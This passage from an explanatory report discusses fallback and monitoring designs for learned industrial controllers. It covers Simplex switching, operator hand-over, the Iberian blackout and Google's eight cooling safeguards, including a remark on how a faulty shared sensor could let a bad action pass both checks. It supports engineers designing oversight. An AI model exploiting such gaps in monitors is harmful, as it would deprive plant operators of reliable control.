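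The standby loop therefore has to track the valve's actual opening. At each step, the control system adjusts the loop's integral term so that the loop's output equals that opening. If the valve is 62% open, the normal opening is 50% and the proportional term is 5 points, the integral term becomes 7 points. The loop can then take over at 62% and correct from there.

One reason to keep the fallback controller running in parallel with the learned controller is that a program that starts only in an emergency has no recent readings to work from and may take time to load. It may also have been broken for months without anyone noticing. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex keeps a system safe only if the simple controller and the monitor run in every control cycle. If both share an operating system with the learned controller, one crash can stop all three, so it is better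 to run the simple controller and the monitor on separate hardware from the learned controller.

Blending is another way to avoid a jolt. As the plant approaches a limit, the system gives the simple controller a growing share of the command:

command = (1 − σ) × learned controller's command + σ × simple controller's command

Here σ rises from 0 to 1. Blending moves the valve more smoothly, but Jäger and colleagues warn that the two controllers can cancel each other out. If one would open the outlet by 10 points and the other would close it by 10, an equal blend leaves the valve where it is. Verifying each controller separately does not prove that every blend of them is safe.

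### Handing control back

In the original Simplex, the simple controller kept control permanently once it took over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, noted that researchers had done relatively little work on switching back. A plant that never switches back loses the learned controller's savings after the first false alarm, but one that switches back too readily may keep alternating between the two controllers. If the tank's monitor returned control as soon as the level fell below 84%, the learned controller might push the level up again within seconds.

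Engineers can prevent this with a separate, lower threshold for switching back. If control returns only when the level is below 60%, even the fastest rise takes four minutes to reach 84% again. They can also set a dwell time, which is the minimum time the simple controller stays in charge. On the tank, a dwell time of 30 minutes would limit the plant to switching to the simple controller and back about twice an hour. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), a robot returns to its learned controller only when the dwell time has passed and that controller's next action is predicted to leave the robot inside the safe region.

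The level can be safe while conditions are still unfamiliar. If the inflow stays at an unfamiliar rate for a week and the simple controller keeps the level safe, a rule based on level alone will keep returning control to the AI controller, which has no data for that inflow. If novelty prompted the switch, the novelty detector should also clear before control returns. Engineers can require a person to find the cause first, much as Trane's staff had to switch BCOOLER back on by hand.

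### A parallel fallback in car-parts plants

In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a PID controller always runs alongside a learned one. They work for Liveline Technologies, which makes the system. The system has run in several car-parts plants since 2023 and manages more than 200 pairs of models on ten production lines. In each pair, one model is a digital twin that predicts how the process will behave, and the other is trained on the twin to choose setpoints.

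The PID controller takes over if the learned controller is unavailable, if it proposes a setpoint outside its range, or if an operator overrides it. The PID controller is also the default when a new model fails its tests, as 22% of retrained models do. Gu and colleagues report that production continued without interruption every time the PID controller took over, and that nobody has attributed a safety incident to the learned controllers.

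The plants are real, but part of the performance comparison is simulated. It uses a standard measure of quality, the distance from the average output to the nearer specification limit divided by three standard deviations.

| Control | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (simulated) | 2.63 |
| Tuned PID | 3.05 |
| Learned controller | 3.37 to 3.81 |

The headline gain of 28% to 45% is relative to a simulation of the process without control. The gain over the tuned PID controller, which the plants would otherwise use, is 10% to 25%. Gu and colleagues compared all three on identical production runs. A factory can't make the same run three times, so some of the learned controller's results may also come from the simulator. The figures come from the company's own dashboards and were not audited by an outside party.

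The PID score of 3.05 means that the average output was about nine standard deviations from the nearer limit. Falling back therefore lowers quality very little at these plants, so they can do it often. The known uses of the fallback were also mild: it took over while engineers were changing models, and in one early installation where the learned setpoints made operators uncomfortable. This is good evidence that the switch works in ordinary production, but it doesn't show that a PID controller could rescue a plant already heading for danger. The takeover rules also don't include a calculation of the recoverable region.

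The company also trained its controllers to stay close to established practice. Half of a controller's score penalises setpoints that differ from those the plant had been using. This limits what the controller can gain, but it should make a switch to conventional control less abrupt. When the company removed the penalty at one site for six months, operators reportedly overrode 23% of the controllers. That figure is at best approximate, because the sample was only 15 controllers and 23% of 15 is not a whole number.

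### When stopping is dangerous

Tripping the plant at every sign of trouble is not cautious, because trips do harm too. A spurious trip loses production, and engineers generally consider shutdown and start-up the most dangerous phases of running a process plant. Equipment passes through temperatures and pressures it rarely reaches otherwise, and operators do much of the work by hand. A trip also forces the plant through conditions for which its learned controller has almost no data, since start-ups make up less than 0.1 per cent of the tank's records.

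Suppose the tank shut down whenever its novelty detector raised a flag, including 88 false flags a year. If one shutdown and restart in 1,000 caused a serious accident, shutdowns from false flags alone would cause one about every 11 years. If the learned controller stayed in charge instead, and each of the two real novelties a year carried a 3% chance of an accident, there would be one about every 17 years. Shutting down at every flag would therefore make the plant more dangerous.

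Safety engineers face the same trade-off when they choose how many sensors must agree before a trip. Suppose each level sensor misses a real high level one time in 100, reads falsely high once in 50 years, and fails independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a high level | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | Once in 50 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip the plant | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 25 years |
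| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 in 50 | Very rare |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 1 in 3,400 | Very rare |

Using three sensors instead of one reduces both kinds of error, but three cost more to buy and test. Sensors in the same liquid can also fail together, so the real error rates would be higher.

Some processes have no harmless stopped state. A chemical reactor that gives off heat can keep heating up after its feed stops, so its safe state requires cooling water to keep flowing. A nuclear reactor's control rods can end the chain reaction in seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling for much longer. If a glass furnace cools down, the glass solidifies inside it. Engineers therefore choose a safe position for each valve separately. When the power fails, a spring should close a tank's inlet valve but open a reactor's cooling valve.

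### The Iberian blackout

A shutdown that is safe for one plant can endanger the network around it. On 28 April 2025, relays disconnected generators in Spain to protect them from high voltage, and the power systems of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes it as Europe's worst blackout in more than two decades and the first caused by overvoltage. More than 50 million people lost power, in parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the report. The relays follow fixed rules, and the panel did not identify learned controllers among the causes.

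The voltage of an alternating-current network depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Many of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

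In the half hour before the blackout, the network's power flows oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate that this changed the reactive power by about 100 megavars, the unit of reactive power. The collapse then took less than half a minute:

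| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, so disconnecting them raised the voltage on the rest of the network. When they tripped, the 400-kilovolt network was at 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal European range of 380 to 420. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* explains that the relay acted on the voltage on the other side of a transformer, at the 220-kilovolt level. Operators watching only the 400-kilovolt network would not have seen that voltage.

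An invented example shows how such a cascade spreads. Five plants have relays that disconnect them at 431, 432, 433, 434 and 435 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 kilovolts. When the voltage reaches 431, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 432.5. The second plant then disconnects, raising the voltage to 434, which disconnects the third and fourth. That raises the voltage to 437, and the last plant disconnects too. If each disconnection raised the voltage by only 0.5 kilovolts, only the first plant would disconnect.

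Spain's rules left little margin between these voltages. They allowed the 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The panel found that some relays were set below the required voltage and some tripped instantly, without the delay that lets a brief spike pass. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, asked for a review of the settings to prevent "incorrect disconnections". It has an interest in stressing the generators' share of the blame because it was also responsible for voltage control. The panel also criticised the network's voltage control and found no single root cause.

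EPRI, an American electricity research institute, notes that before the blackout Spain had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and overvoltage protection had often disconnected generators and customers. High voltage also separated two levels of North Macedonia's network twenty days after the blackout, according to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026).

The network's last fallback was to disconnect customers automatically, which works when generation falls short and the frequency drops. It operated as designed on 28 April, but the danger was high voltage, and Albustami and Taha list the disconnection of customers and pumps among the things that raised the voltage in the final minute. Connecting more shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, would have helped. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had to connect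 the rest by hand, which took too long.

The blackout gives limited support to both sides of the argument about who should decide. People could not have intervened in the last seconds, and the panel recommends switching the reactors automatically. But the relays were automatic too, and each one protected its own equipment in a way that harmed the network. Fixed protection works well when a plant's trip affects only that plant, but when one plant's trip can affect others, someone has to design their settings together.

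Learned controllers could create a similar risk. Suppose one supplier's software runs 300 solar plants of 10 megawatts each, and its novelty detector disconnects a plant when the voltage pattern is unfamiliar. The detectors are all trained on the same data, so on one unusual afternoon they could disconnect 3,000 megawatts at once, 50% more than the three large losses in Spain combined. Using different thresholds and delays at each plant would spread the disconnections out, but a better fallback would keep the plants connected under a simple voltage controller.

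### What would show that a plant has a usable fallback

The owner can start by listing the conditions that might lead to a switch and naming the fallback for each. For the tank, the list would include a record inflow, a stuck sensor, a slow valve and a loss of power. The fallback must not depend on whatever has failed, such as the stuck sensor. The owner should also record how long each fallback stays safe. A tank with its inlet and steam shut can be left for days, whereas a tank held at a fixed setpoint may trigger its alarm after 20 minutes.

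The next step is to calculate the recoverable region from measured figures. Technicians should time the valve in its current condition rather than rely on its data sheet, and time it again as it ages. Engineers can then simulate the switch from many points near the edge of the region, including start-ups, and check that the level never passes 90%. They should test the return to the learned controller in the same way.

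The analysis also has to extend outside the plant. If the tank trips, it must establish whether the unit upstream can store its product, and for how long. For power networks, Albustami and Taha have developed a method that calculates whether a possible event, such as one plant disconnecting, would push the voltage at any other relay past its setting before the voltage controls could respond. In simulations of five networks, one of them with 2,000 connection points, the method flagged every event that set off further trips within the time the relays take to act. It requires each relay's setting, and it reports which plants have too little data for a safe conclusion.

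Safety engineers gather such evidence in a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments. The tank's safety case should lead to an estimate of q, the chance that the fallback fails too. If each switch to an automatic fallback costs $100 in lost steam savings, c/L is only 0.01%, so the threshold for switching depends almost entirely on q. The plant should switch when the learned controller's chance of causing harm exceeds 0.11% if the fallback fails one time in 1,000, or 5% if it fails one time in 20.

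By the 3/n rule, the owner would need 3,000 successful switches to be 95% confident of a failure rate below one in 1,000. At one practice switch a week, that would take 58 years. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from calculation and simulation, and the weekly switches are mainly useful for checking the simulator.

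## Do operators handle unfamiliar situations better than the controller?

Handing an unfamiliar decision to an operator helps only if the operator does better than the controller would. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, gives the best-known reason to doubt that operators will do better. Its main claim is that automation leaves people the hardest cases and takes away the practice they need to deal with them.

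### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge argues that designers automate every task they can and leave the rest to the operator. Someone who used to run the plant now monitors the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking the computer's decisions is even harder. If engineers installed it because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

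Operators need skill to take over from a controller, and they lose that skill without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator may be a beginner again after a long period of monitoring. Operators also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves unless they use it and see the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

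The operator also needs a current picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once can act only on what they read in the first few moments. Something is usually wrong when an operator takes over, so the job takes more skill than normal running. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

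On the example tank, the PID loop took over the valve long ago. Once a learned controller chooses the level, operators lose practice at that too. If two real novelties occur each year and five teams share the shifts, each team faces one every two and a half years on average.

Automation can also hide a developing fault. Suppose the tank's outlet slowly clogs. The PID loop opens the valve a little further each day and the level stays at 2.0 metres, until the valve is wide open and the level starts to climb. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes the same problem on a Boeing 747 over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

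Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and from what she knew of industrial plants. She reported no experiment of her own, so others would have to measure the size of the effect.

### Taking over after the automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, and then made the system fail. People who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much control people had kept affected their awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because people had stopped actively working on the problem and were passively following the program's answers.

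Kaber and Endsley tested ten ways of dividing a task between person and computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen, and there were always more boxes than they could deal with. In some of the ten-minute trials, the computer handed back full control for one minute at three random moments. While the automation worked, the students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. Adding computer-generated options reduced the number, which Kaber and Endsley attributed to overload. This suggests that a second source of ideas can take more attention than it saves, though the game was very different from running a chemical plant.

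*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. DOA stands for degree of automation. The lumberjack effect is the idea that more automation improves results while it works and makes them worse when it fails, named after the notion that taller trees fall harder. The analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated and correlated that order with the measured results. A correlation of +1 means that the measure always rose with automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

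| Measure | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | −0.24 |

The losses were largest where automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that included this step, the correlation for performance after a failure was −0.90, though that figure seems to come from only two experiments.

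If the pattern holds in plants, an "advice only" arrangement offers less protection than it appears to, because a controller that recommends a level of 1.9 metres has already chosen the action. A display of the predicted steam use at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres would leave the choice to operators and keep them in practice, but it would take more of their time.

### The dispute over experienced operators

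Most participants in those experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews ran test procedures on a pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. When a relief valve failed to close, crews with more automation did not perform significantly worse, and their measured awareness was better. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". They had also argued, in a reply to a critic, that complex technology is fundamentally different from simple technology, which would make results from simple tasks a poor guide to complex work.

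Wickens and colleagues, who were defending their own model, raised several objections. The valve failed but the computer support kept working, so the test did not show what happens when the support itself breaks down. Awareness was measured by asking crews which readings were important, but a crew in trouble needs to know what the readings are. The crews did report feeling more out of touch as automation increased. Each condition also had only eight crews. Even if all eight had passed a test, the true failure rate could have been as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real plants.

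Their main objection matters less here than in their own debate. Automation did not obviously hamper expert crews in dealing with a simulated plant fault, which is useful to know because unfamiliar conditions often begin with one. But the crews' computer support still gave correct guidance after the valve failed. A learned controller facing a novel input may keep giving confident but wrong advice, so its operators have to diagnose the plant while also distrusting the controller's advice.

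### Control rooms with AI advice

Researchers at Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin tested AI advice in a simulated control room (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*). The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 alarms. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, trained for an hour and then dealt with three faults of increasing difficulty. One group had paper procedures and an unsorted alarm list. A second had the alarms sorted by importance, a third also had on-screen procedures, and a fourth had AI advice as well.

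The paper records what went wrong. People with the unsorted list sometimes followed the procedure for the wrong alarm and went back to the right one after it failed. Several people with AI advice did not notice when it appeared, and others skipped steps in it. When the advice seemed to conflict with the written procedure, participants became confused, and some stopped using the advice. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none managed to. One participant accidentally shut down the plant because the emergency button and the button that closed a window were both blue.

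Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, measured the effect of the advice on 47 students who worked with the same plant and faults. All the students had procedures on the screen, and about half also had the AI. A probability model built by experts first identified the fault, and then a controller trained by reinforcement learning for that fault suggested a valve setting. The screen showed the exact setting if it fell within the range the probability model allowed, and otherwise showed just the range.

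Students with the AI reacted sooner, followed the correct procedure more accurately and reported less workload, but the plant ended up in much the same state in both groups. The AI group was also less aware of the situation, so the abstract's claim that the system increased awareness is misleading. During alarm floods, the AI group's accuracy fell and its workload rose. The AI's advice during these floods called for constant, abrupt valve adjustments that people could not keep up with.

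These results are good evidence that advice makes trained novices faster at known faults. They are weak evidence about unfamiliar faults, because the engineers had trained the controllers on the faults in the test. The lower awareness is still a concern, since a student who has been following suggestions will be in a worse position when the suggestions stop making sense.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to predict which participants would fail. A statistical model of plant readings, alarms and participants' actions identified failures with 95.8% accuracy in the alarm flood, often well before the end. A plant could use this warning to call for help or switch to a fallback. The researchers worked out which of the model's internal states meant "about to fail" by comparing them with the known results, so the method needs testing on new operators before anyone relies on it.

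### Two accidents and a recovery

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve on a nuclear reactor's cooling circuit stuck open and let water escape. A light in the control room appeared to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Emergency pumps automatically began to replace the water. The operators saw the level rise in the pressuriser, a vessel that regulates the circuit's pressure, and concluded that the circuit was too full, a danger their training had stressed. Within about five minutes they had shut off one pump and throttled the other. More than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

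The commission also blamed the operators' training, their procedures and the layout of the control room. Operators at a similar plant had misread the same signs 18 months earlier, but no clear warning had reached Three Mile Island, so the situation was unfamiliar to the people on shift.

Alarms overwhelmed the operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm upset several units, and afterwards a valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind it for hours. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, which gave each of them about five seconds per alarm. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that staff had tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. It recommended that operators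 learn to check whether the liquid flowing into a vessel matches the liquid flowing out, the same calculation that reveals the stuck sensor in the example tank.

After the tsunami of 11 March 2011, staff at the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant in Japan restored reactor cooling, which no automatic system could have done. The tsunami had disabled the pumps that removed heat from three of the plant's four reactors. Automatic equipment had already shut the reactors down, and other pumps kept the cores covered with water, but heat kept building up. About 200 people laid some nine kilometres of heavy power cable by hand and replaced flooded motors. Their managers changed the order of work when pressure began to rise faster at a different reactor. By 15 March all four reactors were cold and stable. The plant had kept one outside power line and its control-room instruments. At the neighbouring Fukushima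 Daiichi plant, the three reactors that had been running lost outside power and most of their instruments, and their cores melted.

Three well-known cases cannot give a failure rate, but they help explain when people do well. The operators at Three Mile Island made their worst mistake within minutes, while the staff at Daini had days to respond. This fits Bainbridge's conclusion that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it. Time was not enough at Milford Haven, where the trouble lasted about five hours and the staff still had wrong information about one valve. Operators need correct information as well as time, and the Daini staff had both.

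### What a one-in-ten failure rate assumes

Safety analysts commonly assume that an operator fails to deal with an alarm one time in ten, the figure used for the tank's alarm layer. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) explains that IEC 61511 requires engineers to include the operator's role when they design and analyse safety systems. Analysts can treat operators as a protection against accidents or as a cause of them, since a wrong or late response can start one. They should not count on the operator who has just made a mistake to correct it.

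The figure of one in ten applies only if somebody is always there to hear the alarm, the alarm does not depend on the equipment that has failed, and the operator has time to carry out one clear, written action that they have practised.

Time has a large effect. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for American nuclear plants estimates how often a control-room crew will have failed to diagnose a single abnormal event after a given time:

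| Time since the first clear sign | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Almost certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |

These figures are largely expert judgement and assume a trained crew, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single row. If the tank's inflow is 12 cubic metres an hour and its outflow is 10, the operator has 24 minutes between the alarm and the interlock, and a one-in-ten chance of failure looks cautious. If the inflow rises to 16, the operator has only eight minutes, and the same estimate looks optimistic even before accounting for the work of adjusting valves.

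False alarms also make the figure worse. Suppose that after months of them, the operator dismisses half of all alarms without checking and handles nine in ten of the rest correctly. The operator then handles 45% of real alarms correctly and fails on 55%. Surges alone would make the tank overflow about once in 3,600 years instead of once in 20,000, even though the equipment is as reliable as before.

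An unfamiliar decision doesn't meet the condition of a clear, practised action, because nobody has written a procedure for a case they didn't foresee. The operator has to work out what is happening and then invent a response. The chance that the operator also fails, q, is therefore probably higher than one in ten in a hurried hand-over. It may be lower if the operator has an hour and can telephone an engineer.

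Engineers can avoid part of this problem by asking operators to take a familiar action in an unfamiliar situation. Cutting the tank's feed is the right response to a record inflow, a slow outlet valve and many causes that nobody has thought of. An operator who has practised it can act before knowing the cause, then diagnose it once the level has stopped rising.

### Designing the hand-over

The first thing to calculate is whether the operator has enough time. Suppose the operator needs 1 minute to notice the request, 15 to understand the state of the plant, 10 to walk to the tank and read the gauge glass, and 1 to act, for a total of 27 minutes. At an inflow of 16, the tank reaches its interlock in 28 minutes, so one telephone call would use up the margin. Even car drivers, who can see the road ahead, may need around 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated system and up to 40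 to stabilise the car, according to figures Schwarz cites in a paper on automated driving.

A fallback can give the operator the missing time. If the control system cuts the feed to 10 cubic metres an hour when it calls the operator, the level stops rising, and the deadline then depends on how long the unit upstream can store the excess 6 cubic metres an hour. Bainbridge gives similar rules. A shutdown should be automatic if it is simple and cheap. People can handle the problem if the process can wait several minutes while they think. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers can't make that response reliable and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

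The screen should help the operator build up a picture quickly. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes a long-standing principle that people should be able to see directly what the automation is responsible for, what it is trying to achieve and what it is doing. For the tank, the evidence above suggests that the screen should show:

- the last few hours of level, flows and valve opening, so that a valve creeping towards its limit is visible;
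- the balance between inflow, outflow and level;
- each valve's measured position next to the position that the control system asked for;
- which controller is in charge now, and what it will do next;
- how long to wait before judging whether an action has worked.

The last item comes from the formaldehyde plant, where some procedures gave no waiting time and participants were tempted to act again immediately. The researchers also concluded that the screen should give one set of instructions, because people who saw two began to distrust the AI, and that the shutdown button should not look like anything else.

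Operators also need practice at running the plant. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Hands-on control for one hour in eight would give up about an eighth of the learned controller's savings, so an owner might settle for one hour a week per team. This practice also widens the experience base, because operators choose levels that the controller would not.

Operators need a simulator to practise tasks that are too dangerous to try on the plant. No instructor can simulate an unknown fault, but Bainbridge points out that an instructor can use faults the trainee doesn't know. Freezing the tank's level reading without warning, for example, would teach trainees the habit of comparing it with the flows. Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. The useful measurement in each drill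 is how long operators take to hold the plant steady within its limits after the learned controller is switched off. If that time grows from year to year, the team is losing its skill. Drills should be announced as drills, because staged failures on the live plant would teach operators to distrust real requests.

Finally, the plant needs to limit how many requests the operator receives. If a proper check takes half an hour and requests arrive at random about once an hour, the operator will be busy with an earlier request half the time. At one request per eight-hour shift, that falls to about 6%. Once the operator has reached the limit, further requests should go to the fallback controller instead of waiting in a queue. If the limit is one request per shift, three false hand-overs a day would use up the whole allowance of a plant with three shifts.

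### A comparison that would settle the question

A simulator test of the controller against operators, like the one suggested for an inflow of 16, should compare at least five arrangements on the same novel events:

- the learned controller alone;
- the fallback controller alone;
- an operator who has been running the plant by hand;
- an operator who takes over after three quiet hours of watching the learned controller;
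- the fallback controller first, with the operator taking over when ready.

Comparing the two operators who work without a fallback would show how much being out of touch with the plant worsens an operator's performance. Comparing the last arrangement with the fallback alone would show what a person adds once the plant is safe for the moment. Most owners have to choose between these last two arrangements.

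Outsiders should choose the events, as in a test of a detector. Some events should require no action, because Alhazmi's language models often intervened needlessly and nobody knows whether operators would do better. Others should depend on facts that no instrument records, such as a broken heater reported by telephone. The test needs some of these events because they give operators their main advantage, but operators would be certain to win a test that used only these.

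The number of runs needed depends on how large a difference matters. A study needs about 430 independent runs of each arrangement to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 5% one, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. It needs about 60 of each to distinguish 10% from 30%. With three quiet hours before each event, 60 runs of the takeover arrangement would occupy a simulator for at least 180 hours. A group of companies with similar plants could manage that, and would learn whether their operators' failure rate is nearer to one in ten or one in three.

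## What plants run by learned controllers have shown

In working plants, controllers run real equipment in real weather, and staff must deal with the consequences. But operators and controllers can seldom be compared on the same rare event, as they can in a simulator. The two best-documented deployments are Google's data-centre cooling and a distillation tower at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. At both, operators first carried out the controller's advice by hand, and later the controller acted directly. Almost all the published evidence comes from companies that built, sell or use the systems.

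### From advice to direct control at Google

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first version, which only made recommendations. Engineers trained an ensemble of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would stay within the operating limits.

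In a live test, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%. Evans and Gao also express this as a 15% cut in overhead, the energy a building uses beyond its computers. At an assumed PUE of 1.12, overhead is 12 units of energy for every 100 the computers use, so a 15% cut saves 1.8 units, or 1.6% of the building's total. Their published graph covers one typical day, with the recommendations switched on and then off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls it the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

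Jim Gao, who worked on the system, later founded Phaidra, a company that sells similar controllers. In Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, he remembers looking at early recommendations with the operators of a data centre in Iowa. They thought the AI had learned the wrong thing, but they tried its advice and energy use dropped.

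This was a strange review because the operators approved advice they believed was wrong. The risk was small because the system, according to Gao, kept to the temperature limits and equipment rules the operators already used, and because a poor setting would have shown up as higher energy use. But nothing in the story suggests that the operators could have told a bad recommendation from a good one.

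*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators asked for a change. They told Google that they had learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but that carrying out its advice took too much effort and supervision. In the interview, Gao says they were tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes. That is about 96 checks a day, or nearly five hours of work if each check took three minutes. Neither account gives the number of recommendations that operators rejected, or how often they were right to, so nobody outside Google can tell what safety the company gave up by ending the reviews.

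### Eight safeguards around one decision

Under direct control, a program in the cloud receives a snapshot of the cooling system every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends back the best one. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards that apply in sequence, starting before the program chooses an action.

Suppose the program predicts that making the chilled water slightly warmer would use the least energy. Before choosing that action, it estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops those with low confidence. It then checks the chosen action against limits the operators have defined and sends the instruction to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits before changing anything. Google counts the two checks against limits as one safeguard and the constant communication between the cloud and the site as another.

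The other five safeguards apply afterwards. Monitoring software continuously checks whether the AI has broken a limit. If it has, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, smoothly enough to avoid jolting the equipment. Conventional rules are ready to run the cooling whenever the AI is not in control mode. An operator can also override the AI at any time.

Only the confidence estimate addresses novelty, and as with any ensemble, all the networks can give the same wrong answer. The later steps check whether the plant is within its limits, which also works in unfamiliar conditions if someone has set suitable limits and the sensors are accurate. If both layers of verification relied on one faulty temperature sensor, both could pass a bad action.

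Gamble and Gao don't say how often each safeguard acted. With those counts, an engineer could see whether the confidence estimate or the fixed limits stopped most of the poor actions.

### The price of a narrow operating range

Google deliberately limited the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which Gamble and Gao describe as trading energy savings for safety and reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra degree of chilled-water temperature saves 3% of the cooling energy, and the equipment could safely run 4 °C warmer. A controller limited to 1 °C warmer saves 3% and gives up roughly another 9%. In return, its actions stay closer to those in its training data. The restriction can't prevent unfamiliar conditions, such as a record heatwave.

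Google has not published how much energy saving it gave up by restricting the controller. Direct control saved about 12% at its launch in 2018, compared with 40% in the 2016 test, but the difference does not show the effect of the restriction because the two figures are not comparable. The 2016 figure comes from one live data centre, while the 2018 figure covers a different period and measures energy per unit of cooling.

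Over nine months the saving rose from 12% to about 30%. Over much the same period, the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million, and Gamble and Gao credit the extra data. That is plausible, but weather may have contributed. They plot a trailing twelve-month average against the plant's historical performance, so the first and last points cover different seasons. An operator they quote was impressed that the AI had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water. The BCOOLER trials are a fairer comparison because control alternated daily. Savings in those trials were much smaller, though they took place in other kinds of building.

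There is also some doubt about whether this system used reinforcement learning. Gao says it did, but Google's posts describe something close to predictive control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not treat it as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning unless a public primary source rules out predictive control. Either way, the system's behaviour came from data, so it faced the same problem with novel inputs.

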